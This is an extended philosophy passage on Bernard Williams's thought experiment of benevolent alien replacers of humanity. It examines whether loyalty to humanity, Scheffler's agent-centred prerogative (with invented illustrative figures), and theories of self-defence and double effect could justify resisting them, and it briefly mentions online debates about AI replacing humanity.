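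The replacers are persons by any reasonable standard, so the relevant case has a person on each side. Pugh and colleagues describe a fire with one victim in each of two rooms. If one victim is a permanently unconscious human and the other is a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person, they think the rescuer is obliged to save the extraterrestrial. If the human is also a person, they find it plausible that the rescuer may save the human. Nothing in the victims' own qualities favours the human, so the reason must lie in the relation between victim and rescuer. They suggest that this relation is a shared history, since only humans went through together the biological and cultural development of the capacities that set them apart from other animals.

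This is weak support for resisting the replacers. The case has one victim in each room, so it shows only that loyalty may decide between otherwise equal options, whereas the replacers' outcome is stipulated to be better. Pugh and colleagues call these reasons weak, and say that they apply only once people have met their more stringent duties to non-human persons. In the harm version of replacement, people have not met those duties, because they are injuring beings who will exist whatever happens, so loyalty would have no weight.

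The better-lives version is less clear, since it is hard to see how anyone could owe something to beings who will never exist if the resisters win. Shiller's argument suggests that there is a duty to bring about better lives that is owed to nobody in particular. If there is no such duty, even a weak loyalty might count here. Pugh and colleagues were writing about genetic and other enhancements, not about aliens, and they might not welcome this use of their account.

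### Race and nation

If a rescuer may choose the human victim because that victim is one of us, why may a white rescuer not choose the white victim? Pugh and colleagues agree that, at the pier, sharing someone's race or sex would not justify saving that person and letting two others drown.

Williams gives two grounds for treating species differently in *The Human Prejudice*. One is that racists and sexists who have to defend themselves rarely stop at "he's black" or "she's a woman". They go on to make false claims about intelligence or character, which serve to keep the system going. People who favour human beings generally don't make further claims of this kind. Savulescu replies that this difference is an accident, since a racist could drop the claims and simply prefer his own race. He seems to be right that this would not make the racist's preference any more respectable. But Grau is also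 right that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work, and Williams himself admitted that the difference doesn't prove the human preference innocent.

The other ground, that animals can't ask for justifications, is better. A white man who thinks that the only question about people of colour is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they can ask him for a justification. Hens can't, so preferring humans to hens is different from racism. But the resisters can't use this distinction, the best in the essay, because the aliens can ask too. Williams says that anyone who still thought, once the aliens had landed, that it was just a question of how we should treat *them* would have "seriously underestimated the problem".

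Teaching notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, point out that humans who side with other creatures also do so from a human point of view. The claim that human beings can only take a human point of view therefore doesn't support loyalty to humanity.

A defender of the resisters might appeal to kinship or shared history, but either could also justify loyalty to other groups. *Decent Conduct toward Animals* warns that if people respect one another merely because they are closely related, it is hard to see why devotion to one's ethnic group, or to apes in general, would be less justified. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has used shared history to defend partiality towards fellow nationals. Pugh and colleagues can answer that the history of how people became persons matters more than the history of a nation such as Portugal. They may be right, but a Portuguese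 patriot could disagree without making any obvious mistake.

John Cottingham, another defender of partiality, proposed that a partiality is justified if it would have to be part of all or most plausible blueprints for human flourishing. He thinks partiality to one's own race or sex fails this test because the evidence suggests that people have more opportunity to flourish without it. Pugh and colleagues object that this makes the wrongness of racism depend on how the evidence turns out. Applying the test to species raises another difficulty, since the replacers would surely ask why the blueprint should be for *human* flourishing. Cottingham and Scheffler are two of the philosophers who have done most to make partiality respectable, and both were sceptical that their own accounts could support partiality for humanity.

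The comparison with nations helps the resisters' case more. Williams remarks that critically minded people tend to oppose group loyalty in dominant groups and favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that a dominant group's loyalty often keeps others down, while a subordinate group's loyalty may be all that prevents it from disappearing. Humans are dominant over the chickens they farm, but would be subordinate if the replacers came. Someone could therefore distrust species loyalty in the first case and respect it in the second.

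Most people think that a small country may refuse to be absorbed by a larger, better-run neighbour, even if the people of the two countries, taken together, would be better off. Its citizens need no reason beyond the fact that it is their country. But if a country prospers by damming a river that farmers downstream depend on, its citizens can hardly defend the dam by citing patriotism. The better-lives version of replacement resembles the first case and the harm version resembles the second, although a country that absorbs another, unlike a replacer, normally leaves its people alive.

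Patriotism also isn't simply a bargain. *Is Patriotism a Virtue* (1984), a lecture by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, distinguishes the special kind of gratitude involved in patriotism from repayment for benefits received. If loyalty were repayment, the replacers could win it by being more generous than humanity had been, but a person who changed sides for that reason would look like a mercenary.

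In *The Limits of Loyalty* (2007), Simon Keller argues that patriotism tends to involve bad faith. Patriots keep believing that their country has fine qualities out of loyalty rather than because of the evidence, but can't admit this to themselves. The resisters in the thought experiment can escape this criticism because they grant that the aliens are right about the outcome. So can Williams, who felt loyal to humanity while finding much to loathe in human beings. Members of an actual resistance movement would probably be less honest, and would soon be telling one another that the aliens' societies were less peaceful than they looked.

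None of this entirely removes the suspicion of prejudice. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) defends Williams against Savulescu and concludes that there is nothing *obviously* wrong with being a speciesist. The comparisons with race and nation cannot support a much stronger conclusion.

### Loyal to whom?

Loyalty to humanity may mean loyalty to the people now alive, to their descendants or to the species. Williams writes about the species, but his example of a burning building involves living people.

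In online arguments about whether AI should replace humanity, opponents sometimes compare loyalty to humanity with love of family. They would not have a sister killed or sterilised so that someone smarter, kinder and happier could take her place. The comparison works fairly well for people who are alive. Nobody can be as close to billions of strangers as to a sister, but the strangers exist, have interests and can be let down.

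Loyalty may be redundant here. The sister has her own objection to being killed, and a passer-by who had never met her could object on her behalf. The same is true of the national and ethnic parallels. If a government set out to sterilise a minority, sincerely believing that later generations would be happier, hardly anyone would call the minority's resistance racist, but people of every other ethnicity could oppose the policy for the same reasons. Seeing what loyalty adds requires a case in which the replacers don't violate anybody's rights. The crowding-out case comes closest, at least if the living have no claim to the resources their descendants would need. But living people lose almost nothing in that case, so loyalty to *them* provides little reason to resist.

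Some participants in the same online arguments say they are loyal to the humans who exist now, and much less to the species and its potential descendants. Someone with this outlook may feel no closer to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of machines. They might even welcome replacers who cured the diseases of living people and let them die of old age.

Loyalty to descendants is harder to make sense of. If the replacers succeed, later generations will never exist, so it is hard to see whom the collaborators have betrayed. Scheffler's account requires a relationship with someone whose needs and interests supply the reasons, and a merely possible great-granddaughter has no needs or interests. People make sacrifices for descendants they will never meet, but they usually assume those descendants will be born. Wanting them to be born seems more like hope than loyalty,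 although it may still be a reason for those who have it.

Loyalty to the species avoids this problem, because the species already exists, and it could give people a reason to oppose all three forms of replacement. It is less clear that people can properly be loyal to a species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual objects of loyalty are persons, families, organisations and social groups. Some philosophers think these are the only possible objects, while others allow anything a person can become attached to. A species has no officers or meetings, and it can't be loyal in return.

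Loyalty to an abstraction has some precedent. As feudal monarchy declined, subjects who despaired of a corrupt king answered charges of treason by saying they were loyal to the institution of kingship and not to the man. Resisters who think badly of most people they have met could be loyal to humanity in a similar way.

People who resist out of loyalty might still have to say whether humanity can forfeit that loyalty. According to the encyclopedia, the object of a loyalty may forfeit it through serious failure. In Williams's story, the charge against humans is that their prejudices breed injustice and can't be reformed, and a person with that record might well lose their friends. But humanity always includes newborns, who have no such record, and it seems harsh to withdraw loyalty from them because of what their elders have done.

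The resisters may be loyal to a line of parents and children rather than to the biological species. Some opponents of replacement by AI accept that humanity may eventually turn into something else, as earlier apes turned into humans, provided that the change is gradual and each generation endorses the next. They object to a break in the line, and they hold that each person in it matters in their own right and not merely as a step towards something better. This fits well with the shared history that Pugh and colleagues rely on. It also explains why the sterilising case is so disturbing even though everyone lives out a natural life. But it gives the resisters a weaker case than they might want, because such a line could continue through adoption. If the last humans raised artificial children and regarded them as their own, as Shiller's proposal might allow, someone with this loyalty could accept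 the succession.

The resisters' appeal to loyalty is therefore not enough to show that they are making a moral error. But these arguments show at most that loyalty gives human beings *a* reason to oppose a better outcome. They don't show how strong that reason is, or that it would permit anyone to harm a replacer.

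## How much worse an outcome loyalty can permit

Even if loyalty gives people a reason to resist, whether they may act on it should depend on how much good they would give up. At the pier, it seems permissible to save a brother rather than two strangers, but few people would think so if saving him meant letting a whole city drown.

### Scheffler's prerogative

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposed a way of measuring such permissions. To the consequentialist rule that people must always produce the best outcome, Scheffler adds an "agent-centred prerogative", which lets each person give their own interests up to M times the weight of anyone else's. His first wording was hard to follow, and Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), restated it more clearly. A person may decline to bring about the best outcome as long as

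L ≤ M × C

where C is what the person would lose by bringing it about, and L is what everyone else loses, on balance, if the person declines. If M is 10, nobody has to give up a leg to save nine strangers' legs, but they do have to give it up to save eleven.

Scheffler doesn't propose a value for M, and he calls the mathematical precision artificial. He argues for a prerogative on the grounds that people naturally care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impersonal importance, and that morality should reflect this. Kagan replies that this concern explains why people would like a prerogative, but not why morality should grant one.

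### From one person to a species

Suppose a single resister could stop the replacers in the killing case of the invented example. She has half a life left to lose, and resisting would cost everyone else a net total of about 200 billion lives' worth of good. To permit her resistance, M would have to be about 400 billion, which would also permit her to let a city drown to avoid catching a cold.

The resister therefore has to count other people's losses as her own. Scheffler's prerogative covers commitments and relationships as well as self-interest, but if her commitment to humanity fails, that is still a loss to *her*, and it can hardly exceed the worth of one life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* suggests that losses to someone close to the agent may count too. To extend this to the species, we have to assume that all human beings are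 close enough to one another and that the full multiplier applies to each of them. The second assumption is especially doubtful. A father who gives his daughter's interests ten times the usual weight would hardly do the same for a stranger on another continent. If partiality for humanity is as weak as Pugh and colleagues think, M for a fellow human might be only slightly above 1.

The table shows the smallest M that would permit resistance, depending on whose losses the resister may count as her own.

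| Losses counted as the resister's own | Killing | Sterilising | Crowding-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers alone | 400 billion | 2 trillion | No M is enough |
| Those of all living humans | 41 | 205 | No M is enough |
| Those of all humans, living and future | 3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

In the bottom row, humans lose 100 units in the killing case and everyone else loses 300 from resistance, so M must be at least 3. In the middle row, "everyone else" includes future humans. Resistance would give them 95 units, which reduces everyone else's net loss to 205, while living humans have 5 units at stake.

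If M is 10, humans may resist in all three cases provided their descendants count as their own, and in none otherwise. This is awkward for the resisters, because loyalty to people who may never exist is the hardest kind to make sense of. The table also shows that the more gently the replacers proceed, the harder it is to justify resisting them. That seems reasonable, since humans then have less to complain about.

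Scheffler's original wording compares how good the outcomes are, not how much each person loses, so in the better-lives version L includes the 300 even though replacers who never exist lose nothing.

### Raising the stakes

With an M of 10, and with all humans counted, resistance is permissible as long as everyone else loses no more than 1,000 units, ten times humanity's loss of 100. If the 100 billion replacers had lives eleven times as good as a human life, instead of three times, everyone else would lose 1,100 units and resistance would be wrong. A defender could raise M to 100, which would raise the limit to 10,000 units, but a critic could then imagine a trillion of these replacers, which would raise the loss to 11,000 while humanity's stayed at 100. For any finite M, therefore, some gain is large enough to make resistance wrong.

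Making M infinite would not solve the problem. Kagan points out that the prerogative differs from egoism only if M is finite. An infinite M applied to humanity would be egoism on behalf of the species, and humans could let any number of aliens die to spare one another a headache.

A more promising idea is to let M grow with the size of the sacrifice. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (Mulgan 1997) rejects Scheffler's fixed proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which a headache might count for five times its normal weight, and losing one's legs or life for twenty or thirty times. This helps the resisters, because their loss is enormous. But if the weight of that loss is finite, a large enough gain will exceed it.

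The resisters might accept this. If humanity's survival condemned a trillion other beings to torment, many loyal people would agree that humanity should give way. The result is much stranger in the better-lives version. Resistance could be permissible if the aliens planned to have a hundred billion children and wrong if they planned to have a trillion, although nobody would be in misery either way. Many people will feel that the number of children the aliens plan to have doesn't affect whether humans may stay. But then they can't be treating loyalty as extra weight on one side of a scale, and they need some other kind of reason for resisting.

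### Limits, rights and constraints

One possibility is that some sacrifices are too great for morality ever to require, however much is at stake for others. Scheffler raises this as a question in a footnote, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests being tortured to death as an example. If a painless death also qualifies, nobody has to submit to the replacers in the killing case, however happy their successors would be.

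Such a limit has no threshold, so the scaling argument doesn't affect it. But it protects individuals from terrible losses, and in the crowding-out case no living individual loses much. The resisters could claim instead that no *group* ever has to accept its own end. Suppose the last forty speakers of a language live in a valley that engineers must flood to save a million people downstream. The villagers could all move to safety, but they would scatter and the language would die. Hardly anyone would say they may keep the valley dry and let the million drown. If the flood would kill the villagers, it would be much harder to say what they should do, but the difficulty would come from their deaths and not from the end of the group.

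The philosopher David Sobel has raised a more general objection to limits of this kind. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* explains it with the example of Joe, who could save Sally's life by giving her a kidney. A morality that required the operation would be demanding for Joe, but one that lets him refuse seems even more demanding for Sally, since she dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a duty is demanding only for the person who has it, and no duty requires Sally to die. This may be the correct use of the word, but it doesn't explain why Joe's kidney should matter more than Sally's life, and the obvious explanation is that the kidney belongs to him.

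That is an appeal to a right. Rights don't depend on how much their holder stands to lose. Someone who never wanted children, for example, still has a right not to be sterilised. But many philosophers think rights have thresholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical rule that permits the intentional killing of an innocent person only if it saves at least a hundred others. Under that rule, the replacers could kill ten billion people only if that saved at least a trillion others. If each of the trillion stood to lose a full life, the gain would have to be at least 1,000 units. The gain in the example is only 300, but a critic can raise this figure too.

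In the better-lives version the critic can't do this, at least if only saving other people can override the right. Making the replacers happier or more numerous saves nobody, so no such increase will ever reach the threshold. This seems to be the resisters' strongest position. But people have the right not to be killed or sterilised whether or not anyone is loyal to them, and that right doesn't clearly help in the crowding-out case.

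Moral constraints, which forbid certain acts even when they would have the best results, could also support some of the resisters. In an example from Williams, a chemist called George is under pressure to take a job developing chemical weapons because a keener rival will otherwise get it. George has strong moral objections to these weapons and thinks it would be wrong for anyone to help develop them. A doctor might feel the same about running a sterilisation clinic for the replacers, even if refusing led to a worse outcome.

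Scheffler finds constraints puzzling because, if murder is so terrible, it is hard to explain why nobody may commit one murder to prevent five. Most people believe in such constraints anyway, but the resisters should hesitate before relying on them, because a constraint against killing the innocent would also apply to humans, and the replacers may be innocent.

### Killing for gain

Kagan pointed out another problem with the prerogative. Most people think nobody is obliged to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But any M large enough to let people keep their money would also let a man kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000, because the formula depends only on how much each side loses, not on whether the agent causes the loss or merely fails to prevent it.

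For people loyal to humanity, the equivalent is conquest. Suppose humans want a planet that harmless aliens have already settled. With an M of 10, a principle meant to protect the victims of an invasion would also permit humans to invade and kill the aliens, as long as humanity gained at least a tenth of what the aliens lost.

Scheffler replied in an essay added to the book's 1994 revised edition. He argues that killing does serious harm to the killer, including horror, remorse, the risk of prison and damage to the personality, so the nephew's true gain is far less than $10,000. This is a reasonable point about the nephew, but it applies less well to soldiers, who may receive medals and their neighbours' admiration.

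Scheffler also argues that a world in which people routinely killed for the sake of their projects would be far worse for others than one in which they only kept their money. The history of wars between loyal groups supports him. But no single killing produces such a world, and the prerogative applies to acts one at a time. Scheffler recognises this, and suggests that the argument may support a general rule against harming others for one's own ends.

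Scheffler also considers building the prohibition into the prerogative, so that people may favour their own interests only if they don't harm others in doing so. Bans on harming are easier to teach and obey than requirements to prevent harm, and they fit ordinary ideas about who is responsible for what. He admits that some readers will find this defence inadequate, and claims only that a prerogative can take this form.

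The revised prerogative would rule out both the uncle's murder and the conquest of the planet. But Scheffler's theory still has no constraints, so it always allows people to produce the best outcome, even by killing. It would therefore permit the replacers to kill humanity, and it would forbid humans to hurt the replacers to prevent this, unless hurting them somehow led to the best outcome. Resisters who want more than this need a theory that also limits what people may do for the greater good.

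### Refusing, staying and attacking

Many acts of resistance harm nobody directly. A clerk who refuses to give the replacers a list of the town's residents is only declining to help. Even a small M would usually permit this, since the replacers could easily get the list some other way, so the refusal would barely hinder them.

In the better-lives version, a family that refuses to step aside and goes on farming and having children is only declining to make room for others, which resembles keeping one's money when a stranger could use it better. Even Shiller does not claim that people have a duty to make room. In the harm version, however, the family's way of life injures others, and the revised prerogative gives them no extra weight.

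Scheffler notes that people can usually avoid harming others with very little sacrifice. Not posting poisoned food to a distant country is much easier than feeding everyone there. Humanity in the harm version is an exception, because by stipulation it can stop harming others only by disappearing. Even so great a sacrifice may make no difference, because duties not to kill can be just as demanding. If a woman can survive only by killing an innocent bystander, most people think she must let herself die.

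Attacking the replacers is harder to justify than refusing to help or refusing to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a personal stake can make the difference in close cases. If killing an innocent person were normally justified only when it saved at least a hundred strangers, saving ninety people might be enough when the killer was one of them. Loyalty might have a similar effect in a choice between a human life and an alien life when the stakes are otherwise roughly equal. But loyalty alone could not justify killing innocent aliens to bring about a much worse outcome. Resisters who attack would have to show that the replacers have lost their right not to be attacked, or that self-defence permits the attack even if they haven't.

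### Loyalty that never gives way

The discussion so far has assumed that morality determines how much loyalty may count for. In *Is Patriotism a Virtue*, MacIntyre describes, without endorsing, a rival view on which loyalty to a community comes first. On this view, people learn what is right from a particular community. The goods that justify its rules are found in its way of life, and its members help one another to live up to them. Anyone who lost this community would probably lose their sense of right and wrong too. An M would make no sense here, because morality could not begin with everyone's interests weighed equally and then add an allowance for loyalty.

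One of MacIntyre's examples closely resembles the crowding-out case. Two communities each need the same scarce land or fuel to survive. Impartial morality requires dividing it so that each person counts equally, but patriotism requires members of each community to further its interests and to be willing to go to war when its survival is at stake.

MacIntyre admits that a patriot may sometimes have to support something that is bad for humanity as a whole. He discusses Adam von Trott, a German patriot whom the Nazis executed after the failed attempt on Hitler's life in 1944. Trott wanted to save the German state from destruction by replacing Hitler from within. To do this he had to appear to support the Nazi cause, and in doing so he unavoidably strengthened it. MacIntyre concedes that patriotism is "a permanent source of moral danger". But he thinks impartial morality is dangerous too, because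 it allows any social tie to be argued away.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) quotes Stephen Nathanson's reply that even if people owe their morality to a community, that community need not be their nation. It could be their family, town or religion. This objection is even stronger against loyalty to humanity, since nobody learned right from wrong from humanity as a whole. A defender might answer that every family and town is a human one, and that the replacers would end them all. But this is an argument for defending one's own town, and it would lose its force if the replacers agreed to leave that town alone.

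Marcia Baron, another critic discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows people to put their own country first on some matters, but only within limits they could defend impartially. An American may favour Americans in this way, and a Cuban may favour Cubans. This loyalty is more attractive than the kind MacIntyre describes, but it would presumably give way once the stakes for others were high enough. The resisters can avoid the scaling argument by making their loyalty unconditional, but then no amount of suffering among other beings could release them from it.

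### Whether anyone must resist, and whether collaborators are traitors

On Scheffler's theory, nobody has a duty to resist, because people may always bring about the best outcome. This permission overrides even obligations to one's children and friends. Someone who sacrifices their own future to make room for the replacers does more than morality requires.

Collaborators, however, usually sacrifice other people's futures as well. When a man gives up a place in a lifeboat, he is being generous only if the place is his own. A woman may volunteer to be sterilised, but that doesn't mean she may help the replacers sterilise her village. Her neighbours have a complaint against her even if none of them has ever felt loyal to humanity.

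A duty to *resist* would need a stronger basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines several arguments that people owe special concern to their compatriots, and finds none of them convincing. People owe gratitude to those who helped them deliberately and for their sake, which most compatriots have not done. Fairness requires people to do their part in a shared scheme, but obeying the law may be enough. Andrew Mason argues instead that citizenship is valuable in itself and includes a duty to put fellow citizens first. The encyclopedia's counterexample is someone who can save only one of two endangered strangers, one of them a compatriot. It seems implausible that this person *must* save the compatriot.

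These arguments are even weaker when applied to a whole species, which has no common laws or citizenship. In the fire that Pugh and colleagues describe, the rescuer may save the human, but it is less clear that saving the alien would be wrong. Parents whose children are in danger and soldiers who have sworn to defend them, for example, would still have particular duties to resist.

If humans have no general duty to side with humanity, someone who openly argues for the aliens, or who stays at home while others fight, isn't betraying anybody. Some collaborators may even claim to be the loyal ones. MacIntyre's patriots are loyal to their nation as a continuing project, and can oppose its rulers for the project's sake. A collaborator could say that humanity's project was always justice, and that the aliens will carry it on more successfully. But MacIntyre distinguishes patriots from people who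 support a country only because it champions an ideal, which people from any country could support. A collaborator who would happily see justice carried on without any humans is loyal to justice rather than to humanity.

A member of the resistance who tells the aliens where her comrades are hiding is in a different position, because she promised to protect them and they relied on her. Scheffler suggests that people who make a promise ordinarily lose the freedom to put their own interests first, but that they may still break it to produce a better outcome. If he is right, she may be permitted to give her comrades away, though she would still be betraying them.

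## Whether well-meaning replacers are innocent, justified or wrongful threats

Loyalty alone does not justify killing the replacers, so resisters who attack them need to appeal to self-defence. Much of the philosophy of self-defence is about attackers who mean no harm.

In Nozick's example, you are trapped at the bottom of a well when the wind blows a stranger into it. She will survive the fall but crush you to death unless you first vaporise her with a ray gun. She is an innocent threat, someone who endangers another person without being at fault. Most people think you may fire. They also think you may not kill an innocent bystander to save your own life, yet the stranger seems to have done nothing that a bystander hasn't.

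The replacers are as free of malice as a woman carried by the wind, but they have chosen to come, and they know what will happen to humanity when they do.

### What makes someone a fair target

On one account, fault distinguishes a fair target from a bystander. In *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1994) imagines two miners trapped underground. Rescuers will arrive in five hours, but the air will last two people only three. One miner then discovers that the other caused the collapse in order to kill him, and that this other miner has a small oxygen tank to survive on. McMahan thinks the innocent miner may take the tank by force, even if this kills its owner, who is no longer attacking anybody. His reason is that when someone's culpable act has made it inevitable that one of two people will die, the innocent one has priority as a matter of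 justice.

This explains why you may kill a murderer, but it doesn't justify killing the falling stranger. Fault also affects how much a defender has to put up with. According to McMahan, a defender has no duty to retreat from a culpable attacker, but must retreat from an innocent one if retreating is as safe as fighting.

Malice is only one kind of fault. A man who poisons his aunt to pay for a children's hospital is culpable even though he means well. The replacers may be less culpable than he is, because they have reasoned carefully and without favouring themselves. If their only mistake is about a difficult ethical question, blaming them might be unfair, and in that case humans could not justify killing them on the fault account.

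Thomson's account makes fault irrelevant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains, she holds that you may kill the falling stranger because the stranger has no right to kill you and will violate your right by landing on you. Critics reply that a falling stone has no right to kill you either, yet stones don't violate rights. In *Self-Defense against Morally Innocent Threats*, McMahan similarly objects that you can't have a right against a person that gravity not act on her. Neither objection applies to the replacers, because they are agents and could turn back. If they have no justification for killing people, they will violate those people's rights, which on Thomson's account is enough to make it permissible to kill them in defense.

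On a third account, people who are morally responsible for an unjustified threat are liable to defensive harm, meaning that they lose the right not to be harmed in someone's defence. The philosopher Michael Otsuka counts people as responsible if they are of sound mind, in control of what they do and aware that it is dangerous. McMahan came to hold a similar view. In his main example, a householder has heard that a notorious murderer is on the loose. The murderer's identical twin, who knows nothing of the escape, comes to ask for a telephone because his car has broken down nearby. The householder mistakes him for the murderer and prepares to shoot. She is blameless, but McMahan thinks the twin is permitted to kill her first because she has chosen to shoot a man and might be mistaken about him. McMahan concludes that the stranger in the well is not liable, because she has chosen nothing, and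 that the common intuition about such cases is an overgeneralisation from ordinary self-defence.

Some critics find it harsh that a blameless person can lose the right to life through bad luck. The legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan, in a reply printed with McMahan's paper, asks how it can be permissible to kill people whom we couldn't even sue. The objection is stronger if the householder believes that the man at the door will murder her child, since parents are plausibly required to protect their children. It seems unfair for her to lose her rights by doing what, on her evidence, morality requires.

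The replacers might say the same, because they too may think they are doing their duty. But the householder was deceived by a resemblance, whereas the replacers know how many people they will kill and that those people are not murderers. Any mistake they are making is about what they may do to people, and they had every opportunity to think about that. They therefore satisfy Otsuka's conditions better than the householder does.

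Jonathan Quong, another philosopher of self-defence, thinks that responsibility is not enough to make people liable, and that they become liable by treating others as if they lacked rights that they in fact have. The householder does this, since she acts as though the twin had lost his right to life. The replacers may not, because they could sincerely say that everyone has a right to life but that the good at stake overrides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Clark's objection that Quong's account spares anyone who wrongly believes that the greater good justifies an attack. Clark seems to be right that this is a defect. A victim has at least as strong a complaint when the killer has overestimated the greater good as when the killer has misjudged the victim's rights.

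However, Quong also thinks people may sometimes kill a threat who is not liable. He argues that each of us has a personal permission to put our own life first, so you may vaporise the falling stranger, and she may shoot back if she has her own ray gun. As with Scheffler's prerogative, it is hard to explain why this permission doesn't let a starving man eat a baby. Quong adds principles meant to protect bystanders, but the replacers would hardly count as bystanders.

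### Good motives and good results

A police sniper who shoots a murderer in the middle of a rampage wrongs nobody, and the murderer may not shoot back. McMahan calls the sniper a "just attacker". He uses "justified attacker" for someone who commits a justified wrong, such as a pilot in a just war whose attack on an arms depot will also kill villagers next door.

Nothing in the thought experiment so far puts the replacers in either position. Their benevolence concerns their motives, and the stipulation concerns only the results. A surgeon who tries to kill one healthy patient to save five others may have kind motives, but the patient is still entitled to push him away and run.

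The replacers may therefore be wrongful threats, meaning that they endanger people without justification, even if nobody could fairly blame them. In that case, they are liable on both Thomson's account and the responsibility account, and Quong's personal permission would let their victims fight back whether or not the replacers are liable. Only the fault account clearly protects blameless replacers.

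A strict consequentialist will object that producing the better outcome is a justification. According to McMahan, this view implies that if killing an innocent bystander would have the best results, the killer does nothing wrong, and the bystander must submit or become the guilty one. McMahan thinks no acceptable account of self-defence could have this implication. Consequentialists may accept it, but the stipulation does not commit anyone else to it.

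Someone might argue instead that the replacers' good character is evidence that they are in the right. *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* relies on a similar idea when it contends that ordinary humans have a reason to prevent the creation of such people only if they would harm ordinary humans impermissibly, which morally enhanced people are unlikely to do. But benevolent people have characteristic faults. A loving father may read his daughter's diary to make sure she is happy, and his love explains the intrusion without excusing it. Although the replacers are also fair-minded and far-sighted, they might still give too little weight to the rights of people who stand in the way of a great good.

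### What a lesser-evil justification requires

The replacers would need a lesser-evil justification for killing people who have kept their rights. In the standard example, which comes from Foot and Thomson, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Most people think the engineer may do so. But the workman still has his right to life, so diverting the trolley must do substantially more good than harm. Like the engineer, the replacers would presumably also owe their victims compensation, but if they killed everyone, nobody would be left to receive it.

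The harm must also be necessary. Suppose two trolleys are each heading for five people, and a bystander has time to divert only one. Diverting trolley A would kill a workman, while diverting trolley B would kill nobody. Diverting A would save five people and kill one, as the engineer does, but it would clearly be wrong, because the bystander could save as many people without killing anyone.

The replacers may well fail this test. In the invented figures, the gain is 300 units whether they kill people, sterilise them or crowd them out, so killing is unnecessary wherever either of the other methods is available. In the harm version, the replacers might have some reason to hurry, because waiting for the last humans to die of old age could allow more harm. A further difficulty for the better-lives version is that the replacers could have their hundred billion happy children on an empty planet,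 if one is within reach. Williams's aliens believe that things will never be better in *this* part of the universe until humanity has gone, which could be true even if there were plenty of room elsewhere.

### Preventing harm and creating lives

Even if there is no empty planet, it is doubtful that creating better lives could justify killing anyone. According to McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, most people accept sacrificing an innocent person only to prevent a greater harm, and creating better lives does not prevent one.

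Even large benefits to existing people don't seem to be enough to justify sacrificing someone. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar contrasts supreme emergencies, in which someone must be sacrificed to prevent a disaster, with supreme opportunities, in which the sacrifice would bring a great benefit. It might be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. But researchers may not carry out lethal experiments on unwilling people, even when they expect the knowledge to benefit millions.

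The value of new lives may justify imposing small risks on others, particularly when everyone imposes similar risks in return. When a town's population grows, there are more cars on its roads and more of the existing residents die in accidents, but few people think the residents' neighbours wronged them by having children. A couple who killed their neighbours to make room for a child could not use the same defence.

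The replacers might reply that they are choosing which people the universe will contain more than adding people to it. McMahan finds it intuitive that if one of two different individuals is going to exist, there is a strong reason to choose the one who would have the better life, but no significant reason to create that individual rather than nobody. He admits that he doesn't know how to settle whether these views are jointly correct. If they are, the replacers have a strong reason to prefer their descendants to ours, given that someone's descendants will live here. This might count in favour of crowding humanity out, since the loss would fall mainly on people who don't yet exist, but it gives the replacers no reason to kill anyone already alive.

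### Removing people who are in the way

In the harm version, the replacers really are preventing harm, so whether they have a lesser-evil justification depends on whether they prevent enough of it. How much is enough depends partly on how they harm people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause it as a means to the same end.

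The replacers might say that they don't intend anybody's death. They only want people to stop doing harm, and death happens to be what stops them. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, notes that the doctrine would permit almost anything if people could describe their intentions so narrowly. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, proposed a version that avoids this problem. It applies even when the victims' deaths are not part of the plan, as long as the plan requires doing something *to the victims* that will in fact harm them. Quinn thinks such choices are harder to justify because they involve an offensive presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes.

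Quinn also distinguished two ways of harming people as part of a plan. In opportunistic harm, the agent benefits from the victim's presence, as the surgeon benefits from having a healthy patient to cut up. In eliminative harm, the victim is an obstacle the agent wants removed. Quinn thought opportunistic harm was harder to justify. This could help the replacers' case somewhat, since they don't want to use humanity for anything and would be just as happy, or happier, if humans had never evolved.

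Some philosophers doubt that there is any general moral difference between using people and removing them. Even if they are right, removing people still seems worse than killing them as a side effect. Suppose engineers have to blast a tunnel to bring water to a city, and they know the blast will probably kill a hermit who refuses to leave the mountain. If he survives, they will be delighted, and the city will still get its water. Now suppose that replacers release a painless gas because they want humanity gone, and a few thousand people survive in submarines. The replacers will have to find and kill them to achieve their aim.

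This difference could decide whether the killing is justified. Suppose the 300 units of harm in the invented example consist of 300 billion beings losing a full life each. If the replacers killed ten billion humans to prevent this, they would save 30 beings for every human killed. That is much better than the engineer's ratio of five to one, and it might be enough if the deaths were a side effect. But killing an innocent person as a means is much harder to justify. McMahan supposes, for the sake of argument, that it would be permissible only if it saved about a thousand others. The figure for *eliminative* killing might be lower, but it would have to be 30 or less for the replacers' killing to be justified.

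### When humanity is the threat

The replacers might answer that they don't need a lesser-evil justification in the harm version. If humans are going to ruin 300 billion lives, then humans are the attackers and the replacers, like the sniper, are defending the victims. Someone who blames humanity for breeding injustice would naturally see it this way.

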